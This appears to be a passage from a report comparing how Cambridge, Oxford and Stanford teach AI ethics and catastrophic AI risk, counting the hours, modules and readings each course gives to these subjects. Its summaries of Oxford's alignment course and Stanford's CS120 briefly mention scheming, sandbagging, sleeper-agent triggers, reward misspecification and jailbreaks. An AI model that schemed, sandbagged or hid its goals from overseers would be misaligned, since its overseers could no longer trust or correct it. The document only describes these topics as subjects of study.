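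The teaching may have changed less than the description. Burden, Belfield and Avin were already listed as convenors in 2023–24, when the University's page did not yet mention safety or risk, so part of the new wording describes what CFI already offered. But the new wording also adds topics. An applicant who reads the site today will expect to study existential risk, forecasting and a fast take-off, none of which is mentioned in any elective summary from the first year.

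### Who decides what runs

According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the electives vary from year to year with the research interests of its staff. Most of the teachers come from CFI, and people from elsewhere in the university may teach an elective. Students therefore learn from specialists who are working on the subject at the time, but a subject can be dropped when one person leaves or takes research leave, even if nobody has decided it matters less.

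Claire Benn directed the MPhil in 2023, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)*. Her own elective was about prediction and knowledge. The current course director is Lucius Caviola, an experimental psychologist who studies how people and societies will respond to increasingly advanced AI. He came to Cambridge from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and co-wrote a book on the psychology of effective altruism.

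There is only weak evidence that the new description is due to the new director. Caviola also leads a research initiative on machines that might have minds, announced on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds* page, and "Digital Minds and the Moral Status of AI" is now one of the nine topic areas. But Shevlin was already scheduled to teach an elective on artificial sentience in 2023–24. Public interest in advanced AI has also grown greatly since then, and a different director might have rewritten the page in much the same way.

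Some of the teachers are on short contracts. In an undated advertisement, *Teaching Fellows x 3 (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) sought three people to help develop, teach and examine the MPhil and the MSt. Each would work 20–30% of full time, initially for two years. A fellow who designs an elective on loss of control might teach it to two cohorts and then leave.

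Students also influence which electives run, because each one on the 2023–24 list needed at least three enrolments. If 16 students took four electives each, the average elective would have eight students, and only a very unpopular one would fall below three. With only six students in the cohort, the average would be exactly three, so cancellations would be likely. Zilka's module was presumably safe either way because engineering students had to take it, but Intelligence Rising had no guaranteed enrolment.

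Fennell's comments confirm that the evaluation and design electives ran that year, but there is no similar public confirmation for the game. If fewer than three students had signed up for it, the other students would have chosen four electives from seven, which gives 35 possible sets. Fifteen of those sets (43%) would have contained no adjacent module, twice the proportion with the full list of electives.

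## Cambridge's separate degree in global catastrophic risk

ITH had no master's degree in catastrophic risk until October 2025, when CSER admitted the first students to its own MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Before then, a student who wanted to study the subject there could apply for CFI's MPhil, but the relevant electives might not run.

Cambridge's rules make this kind of division easy because each MPhil subject has its own scheme of examination, and students have to satisfy only their own. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024) set out the schemes for global risk and for a third ITH master's, in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. The philosophy faculty's degree committee recommended the global risk scheme, and the modern languages committee recommended the one for Human-Inspired AI. An interdisciplinary committee approves essay subjects for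 the global risk degree and publishes the module list for Human-Inspired AI, but neither scheme requires students to learn what the other centres teach.

### What the global risk students take

The degree includes 24 hours of core teaching, split between "Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience" and "Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience". Students also take at least four electives of six hours each and spend eight hours on futures methods. The total is at least 56 hours, compared with 36 on CFI's MPhil.

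Futures methods are ways of preparing for events that past records can't predict. An older description, CSER's *Course Content*, includes horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new threats), scenario writing and robust decision-making. For example, a government might have one plan that works very well if powerful AI arrives slowly, and another that works tolerably well whenever it arrives. Robust decision-making favours the second, because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive.

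In that older version, students took part in one foresight exercise and then evaluated it, using methods CSER had developed. Intelligence Rising would fit this description, but CSER doesn't name the exercise.

The degree also teaches students to question research on catastrophic risk. They study how the field developed and why rigorous work in it is difficult, and they learn to both construct and take apart popular stories about catastrophe. Bias, privacy and surveillance do not appear in the published descriptions. The nearest topic is the field's "ethical and epistemological challenges", which could include whether researchers neglect people whom AI already harms, but could just as easily be about the moral importance of future generations.

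### How many of the hours concern AI

For the degree's first intake, the University of Cambridge listed five "risk drivers": AI, biosecurity, environmental change, global-scale natural catastrophes and nuclear security. Only the teaching on AI is relevant to this report.

CSER does not seem to have published a list of sessions or readings, so one can only estimate how much time the course spends on AI. If the five drivers shared all 24 core hours equally, AI would get 4.8 hours, or about 9% of the 56 hours. But only one of the two original core modules surveyed the drivers; the other introduced the field. If each module lasts 12 hours and the survey treats every driver equally, AI gets 2.4 hours, or about 4%.

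These figures are lower than one might expect from a degree in catastrophic risk, and well below the 12 hours of adjacent teaching that CFI's MPhil students could choose in 2023–24. But global risk students can't skip the core. If it still includes a session on AI, every student gets at least one explicit session, whereas students in CFI's first cohort could have had none.

It probably does include one, although the evidence has become less direct. The University of Cambridge's description for students starting in October 2027 no longer lists the five drivers or mentions AI. But the university's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), a job advertisement from July, lists AI first among the four areas the programme covers. The others are geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster risk studies. With four areas instead of five, the same calculation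 gives AI three to six hours.

The course director, Dr Alexandru Marcoci, has published on long-term risk management, particularly for AI and other new technologies, according to his University of Cambridge page. His job title on the website of the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) includes "Global Risk and Resilience (AI)". His students probably hear something about AI.

The electives are harder to assess because they vary with the staff, as at CFI, and no public list of them exists. CSER wanted to hire a teaching associate on a three-year contract from November 2026, who would lead one elective. Experts in AI governance and in pandemics could both apply, and the choice between them might decide whether students get an extra six hours on AI.

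### New names for the core modules

One of the original core modules was called "A Transdisciplinary Introduction to Existential Risk Studies". The other surveyed risk drivers, risk multipliers and the difficulties of reducing risk. Both current titles refer to "global risk and resilience" instead.

The rest of the description has changed in the same direction. An older University of Cambridge listing, *3 courses offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity*, described the MPhil as the world's first master's programme in existential risk studies, covering human extinction and the collapse of global society. The university now says the degree is about large-scale global risk, "regardless of cause", and still promises to teach existential risk, but as one part of "global risk studies".

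Neither the university nor CSER gives a reason. The simplest explanation is that somebody wanted the modules' names to match the degree's, which was already Global Risk and Resilience in the 2024 regulations. The broader name may also appeal more to students who want jobs in government or industry. The teaching may also have shifted towards disasters that kill many people without threatening extinction, which would fit the advertisement's mention of disaster risk studies. CSER has kept "existential risk" in its own name, so it has not abandoned the idea.

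Judged by title alone, one of the original pair would count as explicit and neither of the new pair would, even if the teachers had not changed any classes.

### The part-time degree in AI ethics

CFI's other master's degree, the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, is for professionals who work with AI. Its short advertisement deals mostly with present harms. The University of Cambridge gave students starting in September 2025 a fuller outline of the course.

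| Module | Main topics | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Nature and History of AI | Technical foundations, current uses, history, the measurement of intelligence | Other |
| 2. Ethical and Societal Challenges | Privacy, fairness, safety, accountability, dignity and autonomy; near- and long-term challenges; global perspectives | Present-harm |
| 3. Governing AI | Policy, codes of practice, impact assessment, ethical design, activism | Present-harm |
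| 4. Theories and Methods | Philosophical ethics, history of science, cultural studies, social science, foresight, design | Other |
| 5. Dissertation | The student's own topic | Other |

No module is labelled "explicit" or "adjacent", so minimum exposure is zero on the published evidence. The "present-harm" label for Module 3 is debatable, because AI policy includes much more than present harms. I think it is the better fit because Jedrzej Niklas, who leads the module, studies digital rights and the use of AI in public institutions.

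Module 2 is the most interesting for a comparison of the two agendas. The word "safety" is too vague to classify the module, but the outline also includes "the relationship between the near- and long-term challenges of AI". That comes closer to promising a class on both agendas than any published description of a compulsory module on CFI's or CSER's MPhil, although the long-term challenges might be problems such as unemployment rather than catastrophic risk. The University of Cambridge used the same words for students starting in 2024, when it taught methods in the first year and governance in the second, so the topic was in the outline for at least two cohorts.

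MSt students must attend four week-long residentials in Cambridge. All their modules are compulsory, so even one hour on the connection between biased decisions and loss of control would reach every student.

The staff biographies make a long discussion of catastrophe seem less likely. The 2025 page lists eight teachers, whose interests include the philosophy of mind, social inequality, the future of work and technology policy. None of their biographies mentions catastrophic or existential risk. This is weak evidence, since students also watch recorded lectures by guests whom the university doesn't name.

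### Three doctorates with some shared seminars

The University of Cambridge's page *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity* lists three doctorates alongside the master's degrees. CFI runs the doctorate in AI and Society, CSER runs the one in Global Risk and Resilience, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI runs the one in Human-Inspired AI.

The subjects overlap more than those titles suggest. Students in AI and Society can research fairness and accountability, as well as the work of AI safety institutes and how well societies are prepared for "transformative technological change". The global risk doctorate may cover AI, climate, biosecurity or nuclear risk, depending on which supervisors are available. Students in Human-Inspired AI build systems, and the university lists "human-level AI" and "responsible AI" among the research areas.

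A doctorate has no syllabus to count, because each student works on her own thesis. But ITH makes its clearest effort to bring students together at this level. The University of Cambridge says students in AI and Society share seminars with those in the other two doctorates. Someone who studies errors in bail scores could present her work there to someone who studies AI and nuclear weapons. The university doesn't say how often the seminars meet or what they cover, so they can't be labelled.

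The University of Cambridge does not mention them when it describes the teaching on its global risk doctorate. It expects those students to attend CSER's weekly seminar, where researchers present unfinished work. Students who attend every week for three or four years will hear a lot about catastrophic risk, but not necessarily about AI.

Doctoral students can also audit master's modules. With their supervisor's agreement, those in AI and Society can choose relevant modules from any of ITH's MPhils, including CSER's. A student could therefore attend all 24 core hours on global risk without taking an exam, or attend none.

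The rule for global risk students is less generous as written. With permission from their supervisor and the people who run the modules, they may audit their own centre's MPhil and modules "in other departments". CFI belongs to the same institute, so its MPhil does not strictly fit either description. It is hard to believe that Cambridge meant to exclude them from AI ethics classes, since the rule lets them audit modules in subjects as far from their own as engineering.

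### Can master's students cross over?

It is unclear from Cambridge's published material whether students on CFI's MPhil are allowed to take CSER's electives, or vice versa. There is also no public figure for how many have done so.

The university encourages global risk students to attend lectures, seminars and events across Cambridge that match their interests, and it offers CFI's students much the same opportunity. But attending these would not necessarily count towards the four electives a student needs.

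The 2024 regulations for the global risk MPhil don't make clear whether the centres share electives. Cambridge sometimes announces such arrangements formally. For example, the same issue of the Reporter lists an undergraduate English paper as also open to students of modern languages. But the MPhil regulations list no modules, only essays, a presentation, a portfolio and a dissertation, so the centres could share electives without any change to these rules.

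Students on one degree may well sit in on the other's classes, since a convenor with empty seats has little reason to turn away a keen student. Students who didn't know to ask would still miss out.

### What ethics students may lose

The new degree offers future specialists in catastrophic risk far more than ITH previously did. They spend at least 56 hours on the field as a whole, work with CSER's researchers and learn methods that CFI's first cohort had no module on. Students interested mainly in AI may have to study a good deal about pandemics and volcanoes, though comparing AI with older dangers is arguably one of the best reasons to take the course.

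The effects could be worse for ethics students. CSER's staff now have their own core modules, electives and dissertations to look after, so people such as Shahar Avin may have less time to teach at CFI.

Demand for CFI's governance game could fall as well. Before 2025, an applicant worried about losing control of AI might have joined CFI's MPhil and signed up for the game. CSER's degree is now a more obvious choice. If five students in a cohort would have taken the game and three of them go to CSER instead, the remaining two are too few to meet the minimum of three that CFI set for its first electives. Those two would lose the class, as would any classmate who might have joined out of curiosity.

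There is no evidence yet that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has left safety and governance to CSER, and the stream it now advertises in those subjects suggests that it does not intend to.

Cambridge could limit the loss by letting each student count one elective from the other degree. A six-hour elective would be 17% of the minimum teaching on CFI's MPhil and 11% on CSER's. But only a session in CFI's core module would raise the minimum amount of teaching about catastrophic risk on the ethics degree.

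## Oxford's courses across several faculties

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI does not appear to run its own degree. It describes its work as research, events and a fellowship programme, and mentions no master's or doctorate. The faculties do the teaching, so a student who wants to learn about both present harms and catastrophic risk has to combine their classes herself.

The Institute for Ethics in AI pays the fees and living costs of a small group of doctoral students, who take their degrees in other parts of the university. Of the six scholars on one of its lists, three were taking a doctorate in philosophy and the others were in law, computer science and population health, so two scholars could have no classes in common.

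This is a little surprising, because Oxford created the institute partly to bring such people together. Three seminars on AI ethics in late 2019 and early 2020 attracted more than 350 students and academics from over 30 departments, according to *Ethics in AI*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Peter Millican, the philosopher who convened them, wrote that researchers in one part of the university were sometimes unaware of closely related work in another. The Institute for Ethics in AI says it now holds lunchtime seminars that anybody can attend, but public talks connect people much less closely than a core module does.

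The table lists seven Oxford courses that deal at least partly with AI and have a published programme.

| Course | Level | Teaching | Who may attend | Explicit sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Alignment (October 2025) | Doctoral | 12 hours of lectures, 12 of labs, one guest day | All Oxford students, but labs only for one doctoral programme | 0 of 5 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Ethics (next in June 2027) | Postgraduate | One week | Students on one master's degree, and outside applicants | 1 of 5 parts |
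| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology (autumn 2025) | Undergraduate | 8 hours | Philosophy undergraduates | 1 of 8 lectures |
| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (Exeter College) | Not stated | 27.5 hours | Students on a summer programme | 1 of 12 lectures |
| Philosophy of Intelligence (early 2026) | Graduate | 16 hours | Graduates, and advanced undergraduates with permission | 0 of 8, by title |
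| Advanced Topics in Normative Ethics (early 2026) | Graduate | 16 hours | Graduates, and advanced undergraduates with permission | 0 of 8, by title |
| Autonomy in the Age of Agents (spring 2026) | Graduate | 17.5 hours | By application, mainly philosophy and computer science graduates | 0 of 9 |

### A week on alignment

*AI Safety and Alignment*, the first course in the table, spends the most time on the technical problems behind catastrophic risk, although it has no session explicitly on catastrophic risk. Fazl Barez (2025) planned a three-hour lecture each morning from Monday 13 to Thursday 16 October, followed by a three-hour lab. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but only doctoral students in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) could take the labs. The AIMS students also had to write a short report to pass.

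Monday covered how a system can end up with the wrong goal. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The lab covered failures of this kind in "grid worlds", simulated boards where a program moves from square to square. For example, a program that earns points for collecting coins might learn to circle a single coin that keeps reappearing, or to walk to the corner where the coins were during training even after somebody moves them.

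Tuesday covered the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. In constitutional AI, much of that guidance comes from a written list of principles. Barez also included evaluation and scalable oversight that day.

On Wednesday the class turned to interpretability and monitoring. The topics included scheming, where a model appears to cooperate while pursuing a different goal, and sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test. Barez had also listed both for Monday. The case study covered "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular date, sets off harmful behaviour. In the lab, students practised activation patching, copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer.

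Thursday's lecture covered governance, the economic effects of transformative AI, and security, including dual-use risks. Dual-use technologies can do both good and harm; a program that helps chemists design medicines, for example, could also help someone design a poison. Four guests spoke on Friday: Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Joslyn Barnhart and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

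The first four days count as adjacent, because none of the listed topics names a catastrophic outcome. Friday counts as "other", because Barez had not yet announced what the guests would talk about. The course is therefore 0% explicit and 80% adjacent. The zero is misleading, since a model that hides its goals from its overseers is central to many accounts of how people could lose control of AI. A single guest talk with "loss of control" in its title would have raised the explicit share to 20%.

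AI ethics is less visible in Barez's programme, which has no session on fairness, bias or privacy. Thursday's lecture on the economics of transformative AI came closest, since that subject includes who loses work and who profits. Tuesday's material on constitutional AI was another chance to discuss ethics, because somebody has to choose the principles, and both fields study whose values a system should follow. Barez may well have raised this in class, but the programme lists constitutional AI only as one of several alignment methods.

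Those allowed to attend also needed a technical background to follow the lectures. Barez expected students to know probability, optimisation and machine learning, and to have trained simple neural networks in Python. A lawyer or philosopher would probably have found Thursday the easiest day, but could not have stayed for that afternoon's policy exercise. Barez did promise to make the lab materials available.

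### A week on AI ethics

Oxford also teaches AI ethics in a one-week intensive course for a very different audience. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics* page lists the next one for 14–18 June 2027. Anyone with a good degree in any subject, or enough relevant experience, can apply to take it as a standalone course for £2,865. Students who want postgraduate credit can earn it by completing a written assignment.

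The course has five parts. The first covers what AI is and whether its development is a pressing moral issue. The second is about whether creating or destroying an AI could be wrong, and when an AI would have moral status. In the third, students compare ways of designing an ethical machine, including fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The fifth covers the use of AI in war drones, autonomous vehicles, sex robots and medical diagnosis.

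The fourth part concerns catastrophe. Its students examine whether AI "inherently poses a threat to humans" and whether people can align their "existential aims" with those of an AI. "Explicit" is the better label for this part because a threat to humans in general, next to a phrase about existential aims, most naturally refers to human survival. The wording is vague, though, and a strict reader could label the part "adjacent" because it never mentions extinction or loss of control. The explicit label gives a share of 20%, and everyone who attends the whole week covers this part.

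The outline does not include bias or privacy, though they may come up under medical diagnosis, where a program can work better for some groups of patients than for others. The outline may be rather old. It includes the question of what distinguishes AI from "other types of machine learning", although most computer scientists treat machine learning as a branch of AI, and it does not mention language models. The teaching in 2027 could be quite different.

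The same week is an option on the MSt in Practical Ethics, a part-time master's degree from the Uehiro Oxford Institute and the university's Department for Continuing Education. According to the University of Oxford's *MSt in Practical Ethics* page, students take one compulsory module, on ethical concepts and methods, and choose five of eight options. Another option, Data and Digital Ethics, is more likely to cover privacy at length.

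Students choose five of eight options, which allows 56 combinations. Twenty-one leave out the AI module, so a student can complete the degree without studying AI. Twenty include both the AI module and the data module, and six include neither. Many students may prefer the modules on psychiatry or on the beginning and end of life, because the director's research is mainly in bioethics and the university lists medicine first among the backgrounds it expects.

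Only five of the eight options run each year. The AI module was scheduled for March 2026 and is due again in June 2027, but Data and Digital Ethics appears only in the second of those years. A student who started in autumn 2025 and takes the usual two years can choose from all eight if the provisional timetable holds, but one who finishes early might miss Data and Digital Ethics.

### Two reading lists that cover both subjects

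The Oxford course that most evenly covers AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk is for undergraduates. The Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy Lecture Prospectus* (2025) describes eight one-hour lectures on the ethics of AI and digital technology, with readings for each.

| Week | Subject | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithmic bias, discrimination and explanations | Present-harm |
| 2 | Responsibility for what AI systems do | Present-harm |
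| 3 | Privacy and surveillance | Present-harm |
| 4 | Moral status and rights of artificial agents | Other |
| 5 | Relationships between people and robots | Other |
| 6 | The alignment problem and "moral machines" | Adjacent |
| 7 | Superintelligence and existential risk | Explicit |
| 8 | Work, play and utopia | Other |

One lecture in eight (12.5%) explicitly covers catastrophic risk, and the same share covers adjacent topics. Of the 29 readings that the faculty does not mark as optional, three (about 10%) belong to the seventh week. These three disagree. Karina Vold and Daniel Harris explain how AI could pose an existential risk, while Daniel Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe from an "accumulative" one. The accumulative kind is useful in a course like this because students can ask whether the harms covered in the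 first three weeks could add up to the disaster covered in the seventh.

The published programme has no information on whether graduate students can attend. The series is not on the faculty's separate list of lectures "suitable for all audiences". Graduate students could probably get a seat easily, but the lectures prepare undergraduates for an examination that graduate students won't take.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a reading list for a course on Exeter College Oxford's summer programme, also includes work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk. The college calls the course an introduction but does not say whether its students are undergraduates or graduates. Its tutorials, with one tutor and two students, are typical of Oxford's undergraduate teaching, but graduate students could be on the programme too. The course should not be counted as graduate teaching without better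 evidence.

The course has twelve lectures, each with one required reading. Sorted by subject, they are mostly about neither agenda:

| Subject of the required reading | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Minds, consciousness, language and knowledge | 5 | Other |
| Understanding, trust and trustworthy AI | 3 | Other |
| Whether to build artificial moral agents | 1 | Other |
| Proxies and discrimination | 1 | Present-harm |
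| Aligning language models with human values | 1 | Adjacent |
| Existential risk from AI | 1 | Explicit |

The reading on existential risk is "AI Survival Stories" by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. It makes up 8% of the readings on the list and probably a smaller share of the pages, since another required reading is a book. Gabbrielle Johnson's paper on discrimination is about proxies, which are pieces of information that stand in for something else. For example, a lender that never asks about race may still use a postcode that largely reveals it.

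Exeter College also runs six compulsory seminars, each with two readings. The seminar "AI Norms and Values" pairs Johnson's paper on bias with the paper on aligning language models, so students can ask whether a model that discriminates by postcode has a biased proxy, a badly chosen goal or both. The next seminar pairs the paper on existential risk with one on moral agents.

### Graduate classes in philosophy

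Graduate students in philosophy have fewer classes on AI than the undergraduate programme might suggest. The faculty listed ten graduate classes for autumn 2025, none with AI in its title. The *Philosophy Lecture Prospectus* (2026) lists 15 for the following term, two of which deal with AI at least in part.

Philosophy of Intelligence, taught by Carlotta Pavese and Raphaël Millière, is about what intelligence is in people, animals and machines. Students read Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence, then Ned Block's argument that behaviour alone is not enough to show it. Lectures also cover IQ tests, comparisons between biological minds and AI, and the "jagged frontier" of what AI can do. None of the titles mentions a catastrophic outcome or a present harm, but the class could still be useful background for evaluating AI systems, which matters to both AI ethics and catastrophic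 risk.

One of the eight meetings in Hilary Greaves's seminar on normative ethics is about AI. Its title, "Willing servitude and the ethics of artificial intelligence", suggests a discussion of whether it would be wrong to create a being that wants to serve. That question concerns harm to machines, so the meeting counts as "other". A philosopher with no interest in AI could easily have spent the two terms on Nietzsche, Plato and Stoic psychology.

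The closest thing the institute has to a graduate course is a seminar from its Human-Centered AI Lab. *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar* (Koralus and McCord, 2026) lists eight weekly two-hour meetings and one extra session, all on human autonomy in the age of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Koralus teaches it with Brendan McCord, an entrepreneur, mainly for graduate students in philosophy and computer science. Students from elsewhere can apply, but places are limited.

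The seminar is mainly concerned with who has power over whom, rather than with human extinction. Fairness comes up in the third week, when students read Joe Edelman's "Freedom, Fairness, and Fidelity" and ask whether AI agents force radical changes to institutions. In the fourth week, they read Alexis de Tocqueville's nineteenth-century warning about a government that looks after people so thoroughly that they stop running their own lives. Other meetings cover open-source agents, the use of AI to help people hold discussions, and what counts as a single AI system if thousands of copies of the same model are running at once. These questions of power belong to AI ethics in the broad sense, but the programme does not mention privacy or biased decisions.

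The extra session came closest to catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was to speak on 20 May under the title "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not". Koralus and McCord assigned one reading on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and another called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". The session counts as adjacent because neither its title nor the programme's description mentions a catastrophic outcome. Counting pages of reading might change that classification, since the readings could discuss such an outcome at length.

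Cosmos Institute's *New Oxford Seminar* announced an earlier edition with a similar purpose, a class on how technology companies could build a concern for human flourishing into their products from the start, with visitors from firms including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2026 seminar ended with a clinic for students who wanted grants for summer projects, after participants won more than £14,000 the year before.

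### A master's degree from 2027

Oxford's Faculty of Law and Department of Politics and International Relations will teach a 12-month MSc in Law, Governance and AI, starting in the 2027–28 academic year. The ethics institute is not one of the departments offering it. Students will study law, politics and regulation, learn some computing and do a group project on a real problem, according to the Faculty of Law in *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc in Law, Governance and AI*.

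The announcements focus mostly on present harms, and neither mentions catastrophic risk or alignment. *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, mentions accountability, fairness, public value, legal responsibility and democratic oversight. One of the two directors, Rebecca Williams, works on the use of algorithms in decision-making, so students will probably hear about cases such as the bail score.

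The departments have not published a list of modules, so the degree's explicit share and minimum exposure are not yet known. An announcement is weak evidence of what a year of teaching will contain. A module on the regulation of frontier AI would fit the degree well, and Oxford has specialists who could teach it, including Trager.

### Putting the two halves together

A new graduate student arriving in October 2025 who wanted to study both biased decisions and the loss of control over AI could probably have done best that term by combining Barez's four lectures with the eight undergraduate lectures on the ethics of AI. Together they offered 20 hours of teaching: three on present harms, 13 on adjacent subjects, one explicitly on existential risk, and three on other matters.

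A student attending both courses would have faced a clash on Tuesday 14 October. The undergraduate lecture on algorithmic bias, the only hour devoted to that topic, was at 11:00, during Barez's lecture on alignment methods, which ran from 10:00 to 13:00. Barez planned to record his lectures, and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy states in *Lectures, Graduate Classes, & Other Events* that it records most of its undergraduate ones. The student could have caught up later but would have missed the chance to ask questions at one of the lectures. Clashes with graduate philosophy classes are a bigger problem because the faculty does not record those classes.

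Only students on the AIMS programme can take the alignment course for credit, and they would have to go to the philosophy faculty for fairness and privacy. Graduate students in philosophy have to look outside their own classes for both subjects, though they can attend the alignment lectures if they know enough mathematics.

Students on the MSt in Practical Ethics could cover much of the ground within their own degree by choosing both the AI and the data modules. For the technical side, they would need something like Barez's course, which they are allowed to attend as full members of the university. The dates suited new students in 2025, because the second of their two autumn residential weeks in Oxford ended on Friday 10 October and Barez's first lecture was the following Monday. A student with a job would still have needed another week off work to attend.

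## Technical AI safety courses at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton

The Stanford Center for AI Safety publishes a list of courses, but most of them cover engineering assurance and have little to do with AI ethics or catastrophic risk. The list still makes AI safety classes easier to find than at Oxford, where students have to look in several faculties.

The list on Stanford's website and the 2026 overview from the Stanford Center for AI Safety together include at least twelve courses. Eight are about machines that have to act reliably: three on robots, and one each on navigation, validation, feedback control, state estimation and decision-making under uncertainty. State estimation means, for example, working out a drone's position and speed from imperfect sensors. Validation means checking that a system meets its requirements. This works best when engineers can state a requirement exactly,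 such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, and a requirement like "Do not deceive your supervisors" is much harder to turn into a test.

Of the other four courses, one is a general introduction to AI. Nina Vasan's course on mental health in the age of AI covers a present harm, and a course on AI governance assigns readings on both AI ethics and catastrophic risk. The fourth is CS120, Introduction to AI Safety.

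Judging by the titles, a student could take eight courses from this list without a class on biased decisions or loss of control. That may suit someone who wants to certify self-driving cars, and the centre tells companies that many of its students are available to recruit. Someone interested in AI ethics or catastrophic risk would do better to start with CS120, the governance course or Vasan's course.

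### Stanford's introduction to AI safety

Max Lamparth, who studies the interpretability and robustness of AI systems, created CS120 and teaches most of it. The course's autumn 2025 schedule has 18 classes, followed by two optional sessions for work on final projects (Stanford, 2025).

| Label | Number | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0 | None |
| Adjacent | 9 | Reward functions and alignment; encoding human preferences; red teaming; interpretability; "Electric Sheep"; jailbreaks; evaluation and governance; the science of model behaviour; scalable oversight |
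| Present-harm | 1 | AI and mental health |
| Other | 8 | What "safe AI" means; machine-learning recap; validation; the impact of data; "Needs for AI Safety Today"; social choice; formal methods and human-AI interaction; a guest class with no announced topic |

The explicit share is zero and the adjacent share is 50%. Red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) count as adjacent because both test what a model can do when someone misuses it.

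The two classes that come closest to being explicit are "Scalable Oversight: How to Supervise Advanced AI?" and "Electric Sheep: What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?" A class on whether AI wants anything is a natural place to discuss loss of control, though this one could have been about consciousness. "Electric Sheep" was optional, and Lamparth recorded it. He required students to attend the other eight adjacent classes, so everyone who met the course's requirements received a good deal of relevant technical teaching.

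"Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype" is harder to interpret, because the hype could be companies' claims about their products or other people's warnings about superintelligence. If Lamparth spent that class arguing about extinction, a title that mentioned it would have raised the explicit share to 6%. According to Stanford's overview, the course mainly covers current solutions and their limits but also includes some discussion of "what future risks we might face", so catastrophic risk probably came up somewhere.

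AI ethics is more prominent in the overview than in the timetable. The overview describes the aim as "reliable, ethical, and aligned" systems and lists fairness among the topics, but no class has fairness in its title. Fairness most likely comes up in the class on data, since a hiring program trained on a firm's past decisions can learn the firm's prejudices.

Three guest classes also brought in ethical questions. Martin Castillo-Quintana of the University of Chicago taught social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Engineers need something like it when users disagree about how a chatbot should behave. Declan Grabb and Andrea Vallone of OpenAI spoke about mental health. Deb Raji of Berkeley, who worked on the 2021 survey of AI ethics syllabi, taught the third class. Stanford had not announced her topic, so the class counts as "other". If she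 spoke about biased systems and the data class was mostly about fairness, the number of classes on present harms rises from one to three of the 18 (17%).

At least one edition of CS120 also began with a reading that connects engineering to its social setting. A blogger who worked through the course independently reports in *Your AI Safety Focus Is Downstream of Your AGI Timeline* that the first week's reading was "Hard Choices in AI Safety" by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. According to the blogger, they argue that safety researchers focus too narrowly on technical fixes and should learn from sociological studies of complex technology.

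Stanford's inclusion statement for CS120 mentions existential risk, although the course overview and timetable do not. It says that white men in rich countries have written much of the recent work on existential risk, especially on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a major moral priority. The teaching staff say they deliberately chose work by a broader range of scholars, and they ask students to consider how an author's social and economic position affects their views. People in AI ethics often make this criticism of research on catastrophe. The statement suggests that some readings were about existential risk, but it also refers to "threats to the future of humanity", which would fit a course on existential risk better than CS120, so the staff may have copied it from one.

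Stanford (2024) used the same statement for the previous edition, and none of that edition's 19 classes was explicit either. "Electric Sheep" was not marked as optional that year. Jared Moore gave a guest class called "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics", the only title in either edition with both "alignment" and "ethics" in it. The 2025 edition no longer had this class but added the ones on social choice and mental health.

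Graduate students may audit CS120 with Lamparth's permission, but Stanford keeps no record of auditors, and its course description does not make clear whether graduate students can take CS120 for credit. The course is therefore best treated as open to graduate students rather than as part of any graduate degree.

It is also uncertain whether the course is running in autumn 2026. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's overview lists it as an autumn course taught by Lamparth, but under "Foundational Courses" rather than "Current & Upcoming". No timetable for this autumn seems to be public.

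### A governance course with one class on existential risk

In winter 2025, Lamparth also taught Introduction to AI Governance (STS 14 and CS 134) with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science who was helping to write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The course is open to students from all backgrounds. Stanford published a summary of almost every lecture, so the labels for this course are more reliable than those for CS120.

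One of the ten weekly lectures, the last, explicitly covered arguments for and against the idea that AI poses an existential risk, along with what it would take to build artificial general intelligence. The same lecture also covered autonomous agents, spatial intelligence, reasoning, false answers and the future of regulation, so existential risk may have had 20 minutes or less. Attendance was compulsory, so every student was expected to attend at least this one session on the subject. Students could choose to write short papers, but only on lectures 2 to 9, which excluded this one.

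Six lectures cover related topics: evaluation, the Chinese model DeepSeek, jailbreaks, open and closed models, national regulation and international agreements. In the lecture on open models, students weighed easier scrutiny against the danger of misuse, and discussed California's bill SB 1047 and its likely effect on open-source developers. The lecture on international agreements covered whether rules for aviation or nuclear energy could serve as a model for AI.

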